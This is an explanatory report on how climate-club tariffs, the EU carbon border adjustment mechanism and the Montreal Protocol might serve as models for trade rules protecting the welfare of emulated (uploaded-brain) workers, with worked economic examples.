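# Climate clubs, carbon border charges and the Montreal Protocol as models for trade rules on the treatment of emulated workers

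## What are emulated workers, and why would one country's protections depend on another's rules?

An emulated worker would be software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think as that person would, and that does paid work on a computer. Nobody has built one. Economists and philosophers have written about them anyway, mostly because, unlike ordinary workers, they could be copied by anyone with the file and a spare computer. If emulations can suffer, a country might set a legal minimum for their treatment, or welfare floor. Its producers would then have to compete with producers in countries that have no such minimum. Governments face the same problem in pollution control, and have tried or considered trade penalties to address it. Nobody appears to have published a detailed scheme for applying such penalties to the treatment of emulations, so whether they would carry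 over is a matter of inference.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior, at a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer would find the memory or report that it was missing.

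Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of the adult fruit fly's brain, but according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary from the same project, nobody has recorded the activity of any organism's whole brain at single-cell resolution. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, reported estimates that full emulations of the fruit fly and the zebrafish are three to eight years away. The institute puts emulation of the human brain, which has 86 billion neurons to the fly's 140,000, a few decades away.

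A welfare floor only makes sense if emulations can suffer, which is an assumption. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively endorse it. They hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, because consciousness depends on the right kind of computation and silicon can carry that out as well as neurons can. They reject the views of philosophers including Ned Block and John Searle, who is best known for arguing that running a program does not amount to understanding. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical causal structure of the machine, also allows that an emulation on an ordinary computer might have almost no consciousness, however human its behavior. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it lets consciousness vary independently of everything that a conscious mind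 does. If the doubters are right, a welfare floor would protect nobody, and a trade penalty built on it would impose costs with no benefit. The rest of this report assumes that they are wrong.

### How copying drives the wage down

The argument that emulations would earn very little comes mainly from the economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world economy in which emulations ("ems") do most of the work. Copying a trained worker's file onto blank hardware yields a second worker with the same memories and skills and no schooling to pay for, though the copy does need a computer, power and cooling.

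Suppose, using invented figures, that running an emulation costs $1.00 per subjective hour, meaning an hour as the emulation experiences it. If an hour of its work sells for $5.00, whoever controls the file gains $4.00 on every extra hour and has good reason to run another copy, as does everyone else with a good file. As the copies multiply, the price of an hour's work falls, because each additional worker adds less when buildings and machines do not multiply as fast. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses the same mechanism to explain how AI could depress human wages. Another copy is still profitable at $2.00 an hour, and copying stops being worthwhile only when the price gets close to $1.00.

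The subjective hour is the right unit because emulations could run at very different speeds. One that runs at 100 times human speed lives through 100 subjective hours in one hour of clock time. Hanson expects hardware costs to rise roughly in proportion to speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. If so, a subjective hour costs about the same at any speed in that range.

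Shulman and Bostrom (2020) write in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that pay could sink towards "machine subsistence levels" if producers keep making minds and hardware until wages equal marginal cost. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities, once developers have scanned about 1,000 people whose emulations compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful adjustments to those minds. That is looser than a wage exactly at cost, but refusal is still a weak defense, because copies of a thousand willing people could staff an economy even if everyone else rejected the terms.

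In *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, Zhu (2026) argues that the market for computing hardware anchors the wage for work done by today's AI agents, because an agent is a technology for turning hardware into cognitive work. On this view, wages need not fall to zero even though copying a file costs almost nothing. The same reasoning should hold for emulations, so any rule that makes a producer use more hardware per hour of work directly raises the cost of that work.

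Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, he assumes that cheap substitutes for human labor arrive quickly, under light regulation and with strong protection of property. Human workers then earn about what the substitutes cost, perhaps less than a person needs to live on. Wages need not fall immediately. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents an early growth model in which machines first raise human wages by making workers more productive, and later lower them by taking over their jobs.

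Light regulation is the condition a government could most obviously change. Hanson concedes that strong global coordination to limit copying could prevent the low-wage outcome, but he adds that this coordination would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

### Whether such lives would be worth living

Hanson does not regard the low wage as a disaster. Poor emulations, as he describes them, need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or grime. They might work 12 hours of each subjective day, but in virtual offices, and they would spend their leisure in spectacularly comfortable virtual places. He thinks this world does well on a utilitarian count of how many creatures find their lives worth living, and notes that near-subsistence wages were normal for almost all humans before the industrial era.

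Writers on emulation disagree about how to regard short-lived copies. Hanson expects "spurs" to do most of the work, meaning copies that start with the working day and retire or end by its close. He thinks emulations would see the end of a spur as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, and would not call it death. Shulman and Bostrom are far less comfortable with this turnover. Because a fresh copy can replace a deleted mind immediately, they expect economic pressure to erase minds very frequently, and so "extremely large numbers of short lives and deaths". They suggest that a mind that could have lived for centuries but ends after a day may have an especially strong claim to compensation.

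Bostrom's chapter leaves open whether emulations would enjoy working all the time. According to *Superintelligence 18*, the reading group's next instalment, he thinks people who like work would probably be selected, but that there are several unknowns about what happiness is for. He also worries that competition might eventually favor minds with no experiences at all. Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) quotes him describing the result as "A Disneyland with no children."

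Bryan Caplan, an economist writing for Econlib (2016), thinks Hanson is too optimistic even on his own premises. Hanson had argued that employers in advanced industries almost never use pain today, which suggests that it motivates poorly. Caplan answers that they avoid it because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit and feared execution if they failed, and Caplan thinks this fear motivated them powerfully. The historical example is only suggestive, but Caplan seems right that the disagreement is about whether workers can leave. Hanson's comfortable poverty is plausible for an emulation that can refuse to run, but much less so for one whose owner holds every copy. The law largely determines which of these situations an emulation is in.

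### What a welfare floor might contain, and what it would cost

Bostrom and Shulman propose much of what such a law might contain. They write that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it, but they don't think consent is enough, because one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". They would also regulate the creation of minds so that firms make only those that will have adequately good lives. In *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, a post on his blog Meditations on Digital Minds, the philosopher Bradford Saad starts from a shorter list of basic interests, which might include freedom from pointless suffering and from arbitrary destruction. A minimum standard based on these proposals might require rest, some pay beyond running costs and consent before copying, and it might restrict deletion.

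Some of these protections would be cheap if Hanson's figures are roughly right. An emulation retired to a thousandth of human speed would need about a thousandth of the hardware, so requiring employers to retire workers instead of deleting them need not cost much. Saved copies would be cheaper still, since he expects emulations to be able to afford one at least every five subjective minutes.

Rest is more expensive, because a resting emulation still occupies hardware. Suppose again that an emulation costs $1.00 per subjective hour to run, and that the law requires one hour of rest for every four hours worked. The employer pays $5.00 for five hours but can sell only four of them, so each worked hour costs $1.25. Running the rest hour slowly does not reduce this cost, because it uses less hardware but occupies it for proportionally longer. A producer in a lax jurisdiction, a place that has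 no welfare floor or does not enforce one, still pays $1.00 per worked hour.

A faithful copy of a human brain presumably gets tired, but that producer could avoid providing any rest by starting every shift from a saved copy of a well-rested worker and ending the copy when it tires. This is roughly what a spur is. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, so a floor that prohibited them could open a much wider gap than 25 percent. On the other hand, if wages settled at the top of his range, around $4.00 in this example, an extra 25 cents would add only about 6 percent to the price. The 25 percent is illustrative, and nobody knows the real figure.

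### Why the rule abroad matters

Where wages are close to cost, a buyer who can get the same work for $1.25 or $1.00 will choose the cheaper option. The work may be unusually similar, since copies of one person could be on sale in both places. Producers bound by the floor then lose customers or move.

Moving abroad is easier for a firm that employs emulations than for a steelmaker. To escape a costly rule, a steelmaker has to build furnaces abroad, train a workforce and ship the steel back, which takes years. It also leaves behind a plant that it has not finished paying for. A firm that employs emulations can send its trained staff abroad as files and receive the finished work over the same connection. The hardware is harder to move, so the pace depends on how much spare computing capacity the lax jurisdiction has. If it has none, somebody must first build a data center.

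Distance also limits some kinds of work. Hanson calculates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed need to be within 15 kilometers of one another to meet well in virtual reality, because over longer distances the signal delay exceeds their reaction time. Fast teams that have to confer constantly with each other would therefore stay close together. A job that a client can hand over in the morning and collect in the evening does not have to be done nearby.

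Caplan expects Hanson to argue that the emulation economy would begin in whichever country has the friendliest rules, and he replies that even the friendliest countries have plenty of regulatory hurdles. That is a fair point about how fast such an economy could grow, but it is less reassuring for a country with minimum welfare standards for emulated workers. A single capable competitor could undercut that country if its welfare rules cost less to follow, even if its other regulations were strict.

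Saad describes the general problem in *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*. He defines digital minds as AI systems that merit moral consideration for their own sake, which would include emulations if they can suffer. He argues that the price of a service will not automatically reflect harm to the digital mind providing it. Companies will pursue profit, and most customers will not ask how the mind is treated. Where protections are costly, competition can be expected to erode them, even among developers who would prefer to treat their systems well if they could be sure their rivals would too. He proposes that governments impose costs on developers that forgo the protections.

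Within one country that might be enough. But in *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, Saad warns that local rules against creating digital minds may merely drive developers to create them in other jurisdictions, and he says the same of rules that protect the minds once they exist. He presents his arguments as sketches, and no evidence can test them yet. They depend on economic reasoning that looks fairly strong, since a digital mind would be as easy to move as any other file.

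In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson draws a very different lesson from the same gap between price and cost. He warns that if an emulation costs $10 a year to create and the market wage is $100, many people will be tempted to run hidden slaves. He would remove most of that temptation by letting wages fall to near subsistence. The rest rule in the example creates a gap of only 25 cents on the dollar, so it should tempt fewer people to cheat than Hanson's tenfold gap. But a firm that moves to a lax jurisdiction gains the same 25 cents without hiding anything.

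Economists call this kind of move leakage. Regulated production shifts to places without the rule, which undoes part of the rule's effect. They distinguish it from free-riding, which means benefiting from what others do for a common aim without contributing. The emulation case fits leakage well but free-riding less well, because a country that goes on burning coal still benefits when its neighbors cut their emissions, whereas a country with lax rules on emulations may not care how other countries treat theirs and gains mainly by taking those countries' customers.

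Environmental policy offers three models for using trade against one or both problems. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club, whose members would keep a common climate policy and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism charges importers of certain goods for the emissions released in making them, at a rate meant to match what a European producer would pay. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, bans its members from trading those chemicals with countries that have not joined.

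## How does a climate club make joining worthwhile?

Nordhaus designed the climate club to stop countries from free-riding on one another's emission cuts. Under the scheme in *Climate Clubs* (2015), members would agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per ton of carbon dioxide. Each member could reach that price with a tax, tradable emission permits or a mixture. Outsiders would face a penalty tariff of only a few percent. Nordhaus describes the scheme as an extended example of how to overcome free-riding, not as a specific treaty proposal.

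### Why a country acting alone does so little

Suppose one more ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of harm worldwide. Economists call this figure the social cost of carbon, and Nordhaus writes it as γ. In the simplest version of his argument, countries differ only in size, so a country that produces a share θ of world output also suffers a share θ of the harm. Cutting one ton is then worth θγ to that country. A government that counts only its own people's welfare will pay for cuts until the last ton costs θγ to remove.

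The algebra is short. If a country has output Q and cuts a fraction μ of its emissions, Nordhaus assumes that the cuts cost αμ²Q, where α measures how expensive it is to cut. Cutting a slightly larger fraction adds cost at the rate 2αμQ. If the country emits σ tons per dollar of output, the same step removes tons at the rate σQ, and each is worth θγ at home. The country stops where 2αμQ = θγσQ. Dividing both sides by σQ gives the cost of the last ton removed, 2αμ/σ, which is also the carbon price the country would choose:

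carbon price = θγ

Nordhaus estimates that about $4 of the $25 falls on the United States, so a self-interested American government would choose a price of about $4.

The world average carbon price, weighted by each country's share of output, is γ times the sum of the squared shares. That sum is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure industry concentration. For ten equal countries, the index is 10 × 0.1², or 10 percent. For the actual sizes of national economies it is about 12 percent, so the average carbon price would be roughly $3 when the efficient price is $25. Nordhaus got 11 percent from a more detailed model with 12 regions, which suggests that the simplifications have little effect on this result.

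### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Countries can do somewhat better by acting together. Two that form a coalition would each count the harm to both, and so set a carbon price equal to the sum of the prices they would set alone. Nordhaus suggests that the 2014 climate agreement between China and the United States might be an example. But a coalition becomes harder to hold together as it grows, because each new member raises the price all members pay, and so raises the amount a country saves by leaving.

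An invented example shows where this stops. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and every ton emitted anywhere costs each of them $1. Each country cuts one ton for every dollar of the carbon price it faces. The total cost of its cuts, in dollars, is half the square of the number of tons, so cutting one ton costs $0.50, two tons $2.00, three tons $4.50 and four tons $8.00.

A coalition of four sets a carbon price of $4 a ton, and its members cut 16 tons between them. If one leaves, the other three lower their price to $3 and cut nine tons, while the leaver cuts one. Total cuts fall by six tons, which costs the leaver $6.00 in extra harm. But the leaver saves $7.50 because its bill for cutting emissions falls from $8.00 to $0.50, so it leaves. In a coalition of three, leaving costs $4.00 and saves $4.00, so a member is indifferent. In a coalition of two, leaving costs $2.00 and saves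 only $1.50, so both stay.

Under his cost assumptions, Nordhaus finds that when countries are identical, only coalitions of two or three are stable, however many countries there are and however harmful a ton of carbon is. Ten countries would form five pairs, which would double the average carbon price from its level when each acted alone, but only to a fifth of the efficient level. *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency* (Dutta and Mateen, 2025) also finds a limit of three members when countries cannot pay one another to join.

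Nordhaus then used a model of the world economy to test the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that bound a group of mostly rich countries to limit their emissions. He treated its original members as a club with no penalties, and in every simulation the club collapsed until each country was acting alone. The model assumes that governments are narrowly self-interested, so the collapse isn't independent proof that they are. But the result is consistent with the United States never ratifying the treaty.

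### What the tariff adds

Threatening to pollute more is a weak way for governments to discipline free-riders, because carrying out the threat hurts whoever made it. Trade restrictions provide a penalty that doesn't involve polluting more, and access to foreign markets is worth a lot to almost every country.

Nordhaus's model divides the world into 15 regions, each of which either joins a single global club or stays out. It uses 2011 figures for output, emissions and trade. It assumes that each region makes a single decision about joining, based only on national interest, and that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus tests 44 combinations of four carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100) and eleven tariffs, from zero to 10 percent. The carbon price always equals the assumed social cost of carbon, so a higher price also means assuming that each ton does more harm. For each combination, a computer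 search starts with a set of members and lets random groups of regions join or leave if every region in the group would gain. It stops when it can find no such group.

He works through the American decision on whether to join at a carbon price of $25, assuming all other high-income countries have joined. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| | US stays out | US joins |
|---|---|---|
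| Cost of cutting emissions | −0.3 | −11.9 |
| Climate harm avoided in the US | 7.3 | 10.7 |
| Total with no tariff | 7.0 | −1.2 |
| Effect of a 4 percent tariff on trade | −15.6 | 36.7 |
| Total with a 4 percent tariff | −8.6 | 35.5 |

Without a tariff, joining leaves the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off. It would spend an extra $11.6 billion on cutting emissions to avoid an extra $3.4 billion of harm at home. It would benefit from other countries' cuts whether or not it joined. With the 4 percent tariff, joining leaves it $44.1 billion better off.

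The tariff makes the American trade position $52.3 billion better inside the club than outside it. Most of that difference is the $36.7 billion the United States gains as a member from its own tariffs on countries still outside, and the rest is the $15.6 billion it would lose as an outsider. The gain shrinks as the club grows, because fewer outsiders are left to tax. Once every other country has joined, only the threat of being shut out remains. Nordhaus calculates that with a 2 percent tariff, leaving such a club would cost the United States $10 billion a year. That is only slightly more than the $8.2 billion it would save by leaving, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate exercises.

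Members gain from levying the tariff because they are large buyers. When a big market taxes an import, foreign sellers cut their prices somewhat to keep customers, so they bear part of the tax while the importing government keeps all the revenue. If the tariff is small, this gain outweighs what the country loses by importing less. Economists call the lower price paid to foreign sellers an improvement in the country's terms of trade, meaning the price of what it sells relative to what it buys. Nordhaus contrasts such tariffs with sanctions that hurt the countries imposing them, such as European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which are likely to raise European energy prices. The club therefore doesn't have to rely on members' willingness to make sacrifices, provided outsiders don't respond with tariffs of their own.

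### How high a carbon price the tariff can support

No region joins at a zero tariff, whatever the carbon price. Nordhaus reports that a tariff of 3 percent or more captures all the potential gains from cooperation when the target carbon price is $12.50 or $25 (his conclusion puts the threshold at 2 percent). At $50, a tariff of 5 percent captures nearly all of them. At $100, the club captures very little except at the highest tariffs, and even a 10 percent tariff does not bring every region in. With middling tariffs, the global average carbon price is lower when the club aims for $100 than when it aims for $50, because so few countries join.

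The American example shows why. Under Nordhaus's simple cost formula, quadrupling the carbon price from $25 to $100 quadruples the emissions cut and multiplies its cost by 16. The harm avoided at home also rises 16-fold, because four times as many tons are avoided and each would have done four times as much damage. The net cost of joining therefore rises from $8.2 billion to about $131 billion, while the trade effect of a 4 percent tariff stays at $52.3 billion, so joining no longer pays. At $50 the net cost is about $33 billion, and joining still pays. The net cost of joining rises with the severity of the climate problem, while the value of avoiding the tariff stays about the same. This is a rough extension of one country's figures, but it reproduces the pattern in the full results.

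In the model, full participation at $50 would cut emissions by 36 percent and at $100 by 72 percent. Nordhaus concludes that reductions much above half would need better technology. In *Dynamic climate clubs* (2021), which extends the analysis from one period to many, he argues that deep cuts need both trade penalties and rapid technical progress. Unless clean technology becomes cheap, deep cuts are too expensive for a club to enforce, and without penalties, countries can still let others go first. Bourany (2024) looks for the club design that is best for the world as a whole and finds a similar trade-off, in which wider membership requires a lower carbon tax.

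Countries that trade a lot and emit little per dollar of output tend to join. Across the 40 combinations with a positive tariff, Canada joins in 88 percent, the European Union in 83 percent, the United States in 70 percent, India in 53 percent and South Africa in 45 percent. South Africa emits a lot per dollar, so it faces either costly emissions cuts or costly tariffs, and it is one of two regions that lose from the club under many of the combinations.

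One remedy is to pay such countries to join. Nordhaus makes an exception to the membership rules for very poor countries but otherwise rules out payments, because he thinks haggling over them would break up the club. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can propose taking 110 each and leaving the third with 80, and any new split can be challenged in the same way. In Dutta and Mateen's model, however, voluntary payments from members to non-members enlarge the club from three countries to half the world, and if non-members can pay too, one possible outcome is that every country joins. The disagreement seems to come from the bargaining rules. Nordhaus assumes that any majority can reopen the deal, but when payments are voluntary, each country chooses what it gives, so a majority can't impose a new split.

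### Why the tariff ignores how each product was made

Most earlier proposals would have charged each import according to the carbon emitted in making it. Nordhaus calls such charges, which are a kind of border adjustment, carbon duties. He prefers a flat percentage charge on all imports, for two main reasons.

Nordhaus prefers a flat tariff to a duty on carbon content partly because the duty would miss most of the pollution. A country outside the club harms the others through all of its emissions, but only a fraction of those come from producing exports. Coal-fired power stations are a major source of American emissions, for example, but the United States exports less than 1 percent of the electricity it generates, so a carbon duty on that electricity would have almost no effect. A flat tariff is also simpler, because customs officers need to know only which country a shipment came from,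 while a carbon duty requires someone to estimate the emissions behind each product. Finally, a flat tariff gives governments a clear choice between joining and staying out, whereas a duty that varied with emissions would encourage them to settle somewhere in between.

The flat tariff is cruder, but Nordhaus finds that its penalties are surprisingly close to the harm nonmembers cause. If the United States stayed out of a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton, it would emit about 800 million extra tons a year and do $16 billion of damage to other countries. A 2 percent tariff would cost the United States $10 billion. Across all 15 regions, the damage comes to $124 billion and the penalties to $102 billion. Nordhaus accepts that current trade law would not obviously allow such a tariff, and proposes amending it.

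Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, support his doubts about carbon duties with a much more detailed model, covering 18 industries and 19 countries and regions. In their baseline, every government sets the domestic carbon tax that suits its own interest. From that baseline, adding the best possible border taxes lowers global emissions by 1.3 percent, while an efficient worldwide carbon tax would lower them by 37.6 percent. The border taxes therefore achieve about 3.4 percent of the possible reduction.

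They give three reasons why border taxes have a limited effect on emissions. Industries that trade little account for more than 80 percent of the emissions from production. The border taxes in their model depend on the average emissions of a whole national industry, so a single foreign firm gains nothing by cutting its own emissions. And when the taxes reduce demand for fossil fuel, its price falls, and countries without a carbon tax burn more of it. Better data on individual firms could fix the second problem but not the other two.

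Both studies judge carbon duties by how far they reduce global emissions or bring countries into an agreement. But duties are also supposed to prevent leakage, and a charge could protect domestic producers quite well while barely changing total emissions. Leakage looks like the bigger problem for emulated workers, so preventing it would matter more there than it does in these comparisons.

### What happens if outsiders retaliate

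Nordhaus assumes that the treaty would forbid retaliation, an assumption that Farrokhi and Lashkaripour drop. In their version, a core group commits to the club, and every other country then decides whether to join. Members trade freely with one another and set whatever trade taxes on outsiders serve them best, and outsiders do the same to members. For each core group, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour look for the highest carbon price at which every country still prefers to join.

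| Core group | Highest carbon price per ton | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% |
| EU and US | $53 | 18.6% |
| EU, US and China | $89 | 28.0% |

An efficient worldwide tax would cut emissions by 41 percent in this model, so the largest core achieves about two-thirds of that cut. Since every country joins, no country pays the penalties. With the EU and the United States as the core, the first countries to find joining worthwhile include Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey, most of which trade heavily with one or both. Their entry makes it more expensive for others to stay out. China joins several rounds later, and India and Australia join last.

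A climate club can therefore work despite retaliation, but this result depends on two strong conditions. First, the penalties must be far heavier than the few percent that Nordhaus considers. The taxes that serve members best are equivalent to a tariff of about 17 percent on the median product, and most fall between 12 and 26 percent. Second, the core countries must stay committed, which the model assumes. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour check that these countries end up better off than they are today, but not whether one of them would gain even more by leaving.

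In *Tiered Climate Clubs*, Iverson (2024) is more worried about retaliation, especially against a small club. Outsiders may prefer to retaliate rather than join because a small club has less trade to withhold. He cites work by Christoph Böhringer and Thomas Rutherford, who considered whether the EU and China could use tariffs to push the United States back into the Paris climate agreement after President Trump committed to withdraw. They concluded that the United States may be "too big to punish."

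His alternative requires less of outsiders. A small first tier of countries sets its own carbon price, and every other country must charge a fixed fraction of that price, called the match rate, or face tariffs. The first tier sets the match rate as high as it can without provoking a trade war.

Matching also gives the first tier a reason to do more itself, much as a donor may give more when someone else will match the gift. If countries differ only in size, a first tier with a share φ of the world economy, facing a match rate m, will choose a carbon price equal to φ + m(1 − φ) of the efficient one. Suppose the first tier makes up 30 percent of the world economy. It would choose 30 percent of the efficient price without matching, and 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 65 percent, with a match rate of 50 percent.

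Bringing in other countries also makes cutting emissions much cheaper, because even a low carbon price prompts the cheapest cuts there. Iverson calculates that if the United States and the EU made all the cuts themselves, a given reduction would cost 11.3 times as much as necessary. If the rest of the world charged just a tenth of their carbon price, it would cost 2.5 times as much as necessary.

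In Iverson's main results, the United States and the EU form the first tier and price carbon at 60 percent of its global harm, and other countries charge 43 percent of that. The world then achieves about 32 percent of the efficient cut in emissions, compared with 7 percent when every country acts alone. An ordinary club of the United States and the EU achieves only 9 percent, but Iverson assumes that nobody else joins it. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour find that a club starting with the same two members grows to include the whole world, so Iverson's comparison probably understates what an ordinary club would achieve.

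He also does not derive the point at which outsiders would retaliate. He assumes that the highest safe match rate rises in proportion to the first tier's share of world output, and calls this formula ad hoc. If the United States and the EU could not discipline each other, the tiered club would achieve 16 percent of the efficient cut, half as much as in the main results. The tiered design looks like a sensible answer to the threat of retaliation, but how much it would accomplish depends on the highest safe match rate, which nobody has measured.

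### Whether such a club exists

The G7 group of large, rich democracies founded the Climate Club in December 2022, after Germany had promoted the idea, and later opened it to other countries. It became a forum where several dozen governments discuss how to reduce emissions from heavy industry such as steel and cement. Unlike in Nordhaus's scheme, members don't have to adopt a common carbon price, and outsiders pay no tariff for staying out.

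No climate club with penalty tariffs appears to be operating in 2026. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, a trade-law blog post from April 2026, still argued for creating one. The proposed club would drop the common carbon price and let countries use any form of regulation that achieves the club's aim of net-zero emissions.

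## How does the EU's carbon border charge work, and what has it achieved?

The European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism, or CBAM, charges importers of certain goods for the emissions from producing them, an approach that Nordhaus rejected in favor of a flat tariff. CBAM is mainly meant to prevent leakage, which also seems to be the problem that emulated workers are most likely to cause. Its effects are still much less clear than its rules, because the charge has applied only since January 2026 and importers cannot buy the required certificates until February 2027.

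CBAM makes importers pay a carbon cost that European producers already face. Under the EU's emissions trading system, factories in heavy industry need an allowance for every metric ton of carbon dioxide they emit. They can buy allowances at auction, but the EU has given many away to industries that might otherwise move abroad. By 2034 it plans to stop giving free allowances to the industries CBAM covers and to rely on the border charge instead. If importers paid in full while European steelmakers still got free allowances, the Europeans would have an unfair advantage. The European Commission, the EU's executive, therefore reduces the charge on imports to match the remaining free allowances, under rules it set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025).

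### Calculating an importer's bill

CBAM covers iron and steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. An importer is exempt if it brings in less than 50 tons of steel, aluminum, cement and fertilizer combined in a year, but hydrogen and electricity have no minimum. Until an amendment in 2025, the exemption applied to consignments worth up to €150. According to the amendment's text, published by the Council of the EU, a small proportion of importers accounts for the vast majority of the emissions. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the EU chose the new threshold to keep at least 99 percent of emissions in the scheme while supposedly exempting 90 percent of importers.

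Importers above the threshold must register as authorized declarants. Once a year they report how much they imported and its embedded emissions, meaning those released in making the product and its input materials. These include emissions from generating the electricity used to make cement and fertilizer, but not steel and aluminum, according to *CBAM certificates and price*, a guide from the Luxembourg authorities.

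An importer can either report the foreign plant's actual emissions, which an independent verifier must confirm, or use a default value. The Commission has set a default for each covered product from each country, in tables that fill 2,400 pages. Each default is the country's average emissions per ton of product, or the average of the ten highest-emitting exporters if the country lacks reliable data, plus a mark-up. According to ICAP's *EU CBAM enters compliance phase and outlines path ahead*, the mark-up for most goods is 10 percent in 2026, 20 percent in 2027 and 30 percent from 2028. For fertilizer it is about 1 percent.

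An invented example shows why the mark-up is useful. Suppose a country has three steel mills, which emit one, two and three tons of carbon dioxide per ton of steel. If the default were the average, two tons, the cleanest mill would get its emissions verified, while the dirtiest would use the default and avoid the charge on a third of its emissions. A 30 percent mark-up raises the default to 2.6 tons. The dirtiest mill still gains by using the default, but gains less, and the middle mill now has a reason to get its emissions verified too.

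Electricity is harder to trace than steel because power from different stations mixes in the grid, so the EU expects importers to rely heavily on default emissions values. To use an actual figure instead, an importer needs evidence such as smart meters at both ends, a direct technical link and no congestion along the way, according to HSF Kramer. Of the goods CBAM covers, electricity is probably the most similar to work delivered over a network.

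Importers pay by handing over certificates, each of which covers one ton of carbon dioxide and costs the average auction price of an EU allowance. For each ton of a product, the number they need is:

certificates = embedded emissions − (benchmark × CBAM factor) − credit for a carbon price paid abroad

The benchmark is based on the emissions of the most efficient tenth of European plants. The CBAM factor is the share of the benchmark that still counts towards free allowances. It is 97.5 percent in 2026 and falls to zero by 2034. The full formula also includes a factor that keeps total free allowances within the EU's cap, but it equals 100 percent in 2026 and so has no effect that year.

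### The charge on a ton of Indian steel

The Commission set the certificate price for the first quarter of 2026 at €75.36. Smith reported in *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* that, at this price, an importer using default values would be charged €254.13 per ton of Indian hot-rolled coil (sheet steel wound into a roll). That implies 3.37 certificates per ton.

The total also depends on two other figures. *What is the CBAM mark-up on steel default values?*, by the consultancy GreenSutra, gives India's default before the mark-up as 4.28 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of steel. The benchmark for coil made in a blast furnace is 1.370 tons, according to Fastmarkets' *EU Commission finalizes CBAM benchmarks, default values ahead of January 2026 launch*. The table compares the default with a hypothetical mill that has verified emissions of two tons and gets the same deduction.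 Neither column includes a credit for a carbon price paid in India.

| Per ton of steel | Default value | Verified at 2 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded emissions | 4.28 | 2.00 |
| Emissions after 10 percent mark-up | 4.708 | no mark-up |
| Deduction for free allowances (1.370 × 0.975) | −1.336 | −1.336 |
| Certificates needed | 3.372 | 0.664 |
| Charge at €75.36 | €254.13 | €50.06 |

The verified figure is about a fifth of the default one. Smith reports a similar estimate from CarbonChain's product manager and CBAM lead, who said actual values could reduce the charge five-fold. A European mill with the same emissions and free allowances would also pay about €50. CBAM is meant to equalize these costs, and it roughly does so for the importer using verified emissions, but the importer using the default pays far more.

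Only €32 of the €254 comes from the mark-up. Most of the gap comes from the default itself, which is more than twice the hypothetical mill's emissions. McCloskey's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic* reports that some people in the industry have called the data behind the defaults "illogical" or "unrepresentative". It traces the figures to a model from the Commission's research center and to public statistics. According to an amending text on the legal site Europalov, some of the published defaults were wrong.

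McCloskey reported in *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote* that a shipload of Indian coil sold to an Italian buyer in December 2025 for about €430 a ton, including freight. The default charge would add 59 percent to that price, and the verified charge about 12 percent. On a cargo of 45,000 tons, the difference is roughly €9 million, enough to pay for extensive verification. Even the verified charge is higher than the tariff of a few percent that Nordhaus proposed, though his tariff would apply to everything a country exports.

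Certificates cost €75.28 in the second quarter, almost the same as in the first, but rose to €82.32 in the third, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026*. At the third-quarter price, the default charge on Indian coil is €277.60. The charge will also rise as the mark-up grows and the deduction shrinks. If the default and the benchmark stayed the same and certificates were at their first-quarter price, it would be about €289 in 2027 and €419 in 2034.

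### Credit for a carbon price paid abroad

A country that prices carbon can keep some of the money importers would otherwise pay the EU. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* lists carbon pricing systems in Türkiye, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom among those the Commission recognizes. The deduction covers only what the producer paid after free allowances, refunds and other compensation.

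In a hypothetical example, a foreign mill emits two tons of CO2 per ton of steel and faces a local carbon price of €20, but gets free allowances for 80 percent of its emissions. It pays €8 per ton of steel instead of the €40 it would pay without the allowances. If a certificate costs €80, the importer can deduct that €8, or a tenth of a certificate, for each ton of steel. A government therefore can't get its exporters a large credit by announcing a carbon price and then exempting them from most of it.

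The foreign system must also cover goods sold at home, not just exports. Otherwise a government could tax only the steel exported to Europe and collect the revenue without changing anything else. This condition makes the credit better for the climate but less attractive to governments, because a country that sells a tenth of its steel to Europe has to price the emissions from all its steel to recover the charge on that tenth.

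Importers who use default emissions can claim credit only for a default carbon price that the Commission sets for the exporting country. Those who report actual emissions can use either that default or a carbon price that an independent certifier has confirmed. A producer therefore needs to document its emissions to get full credit for any carbon tax it has paid.

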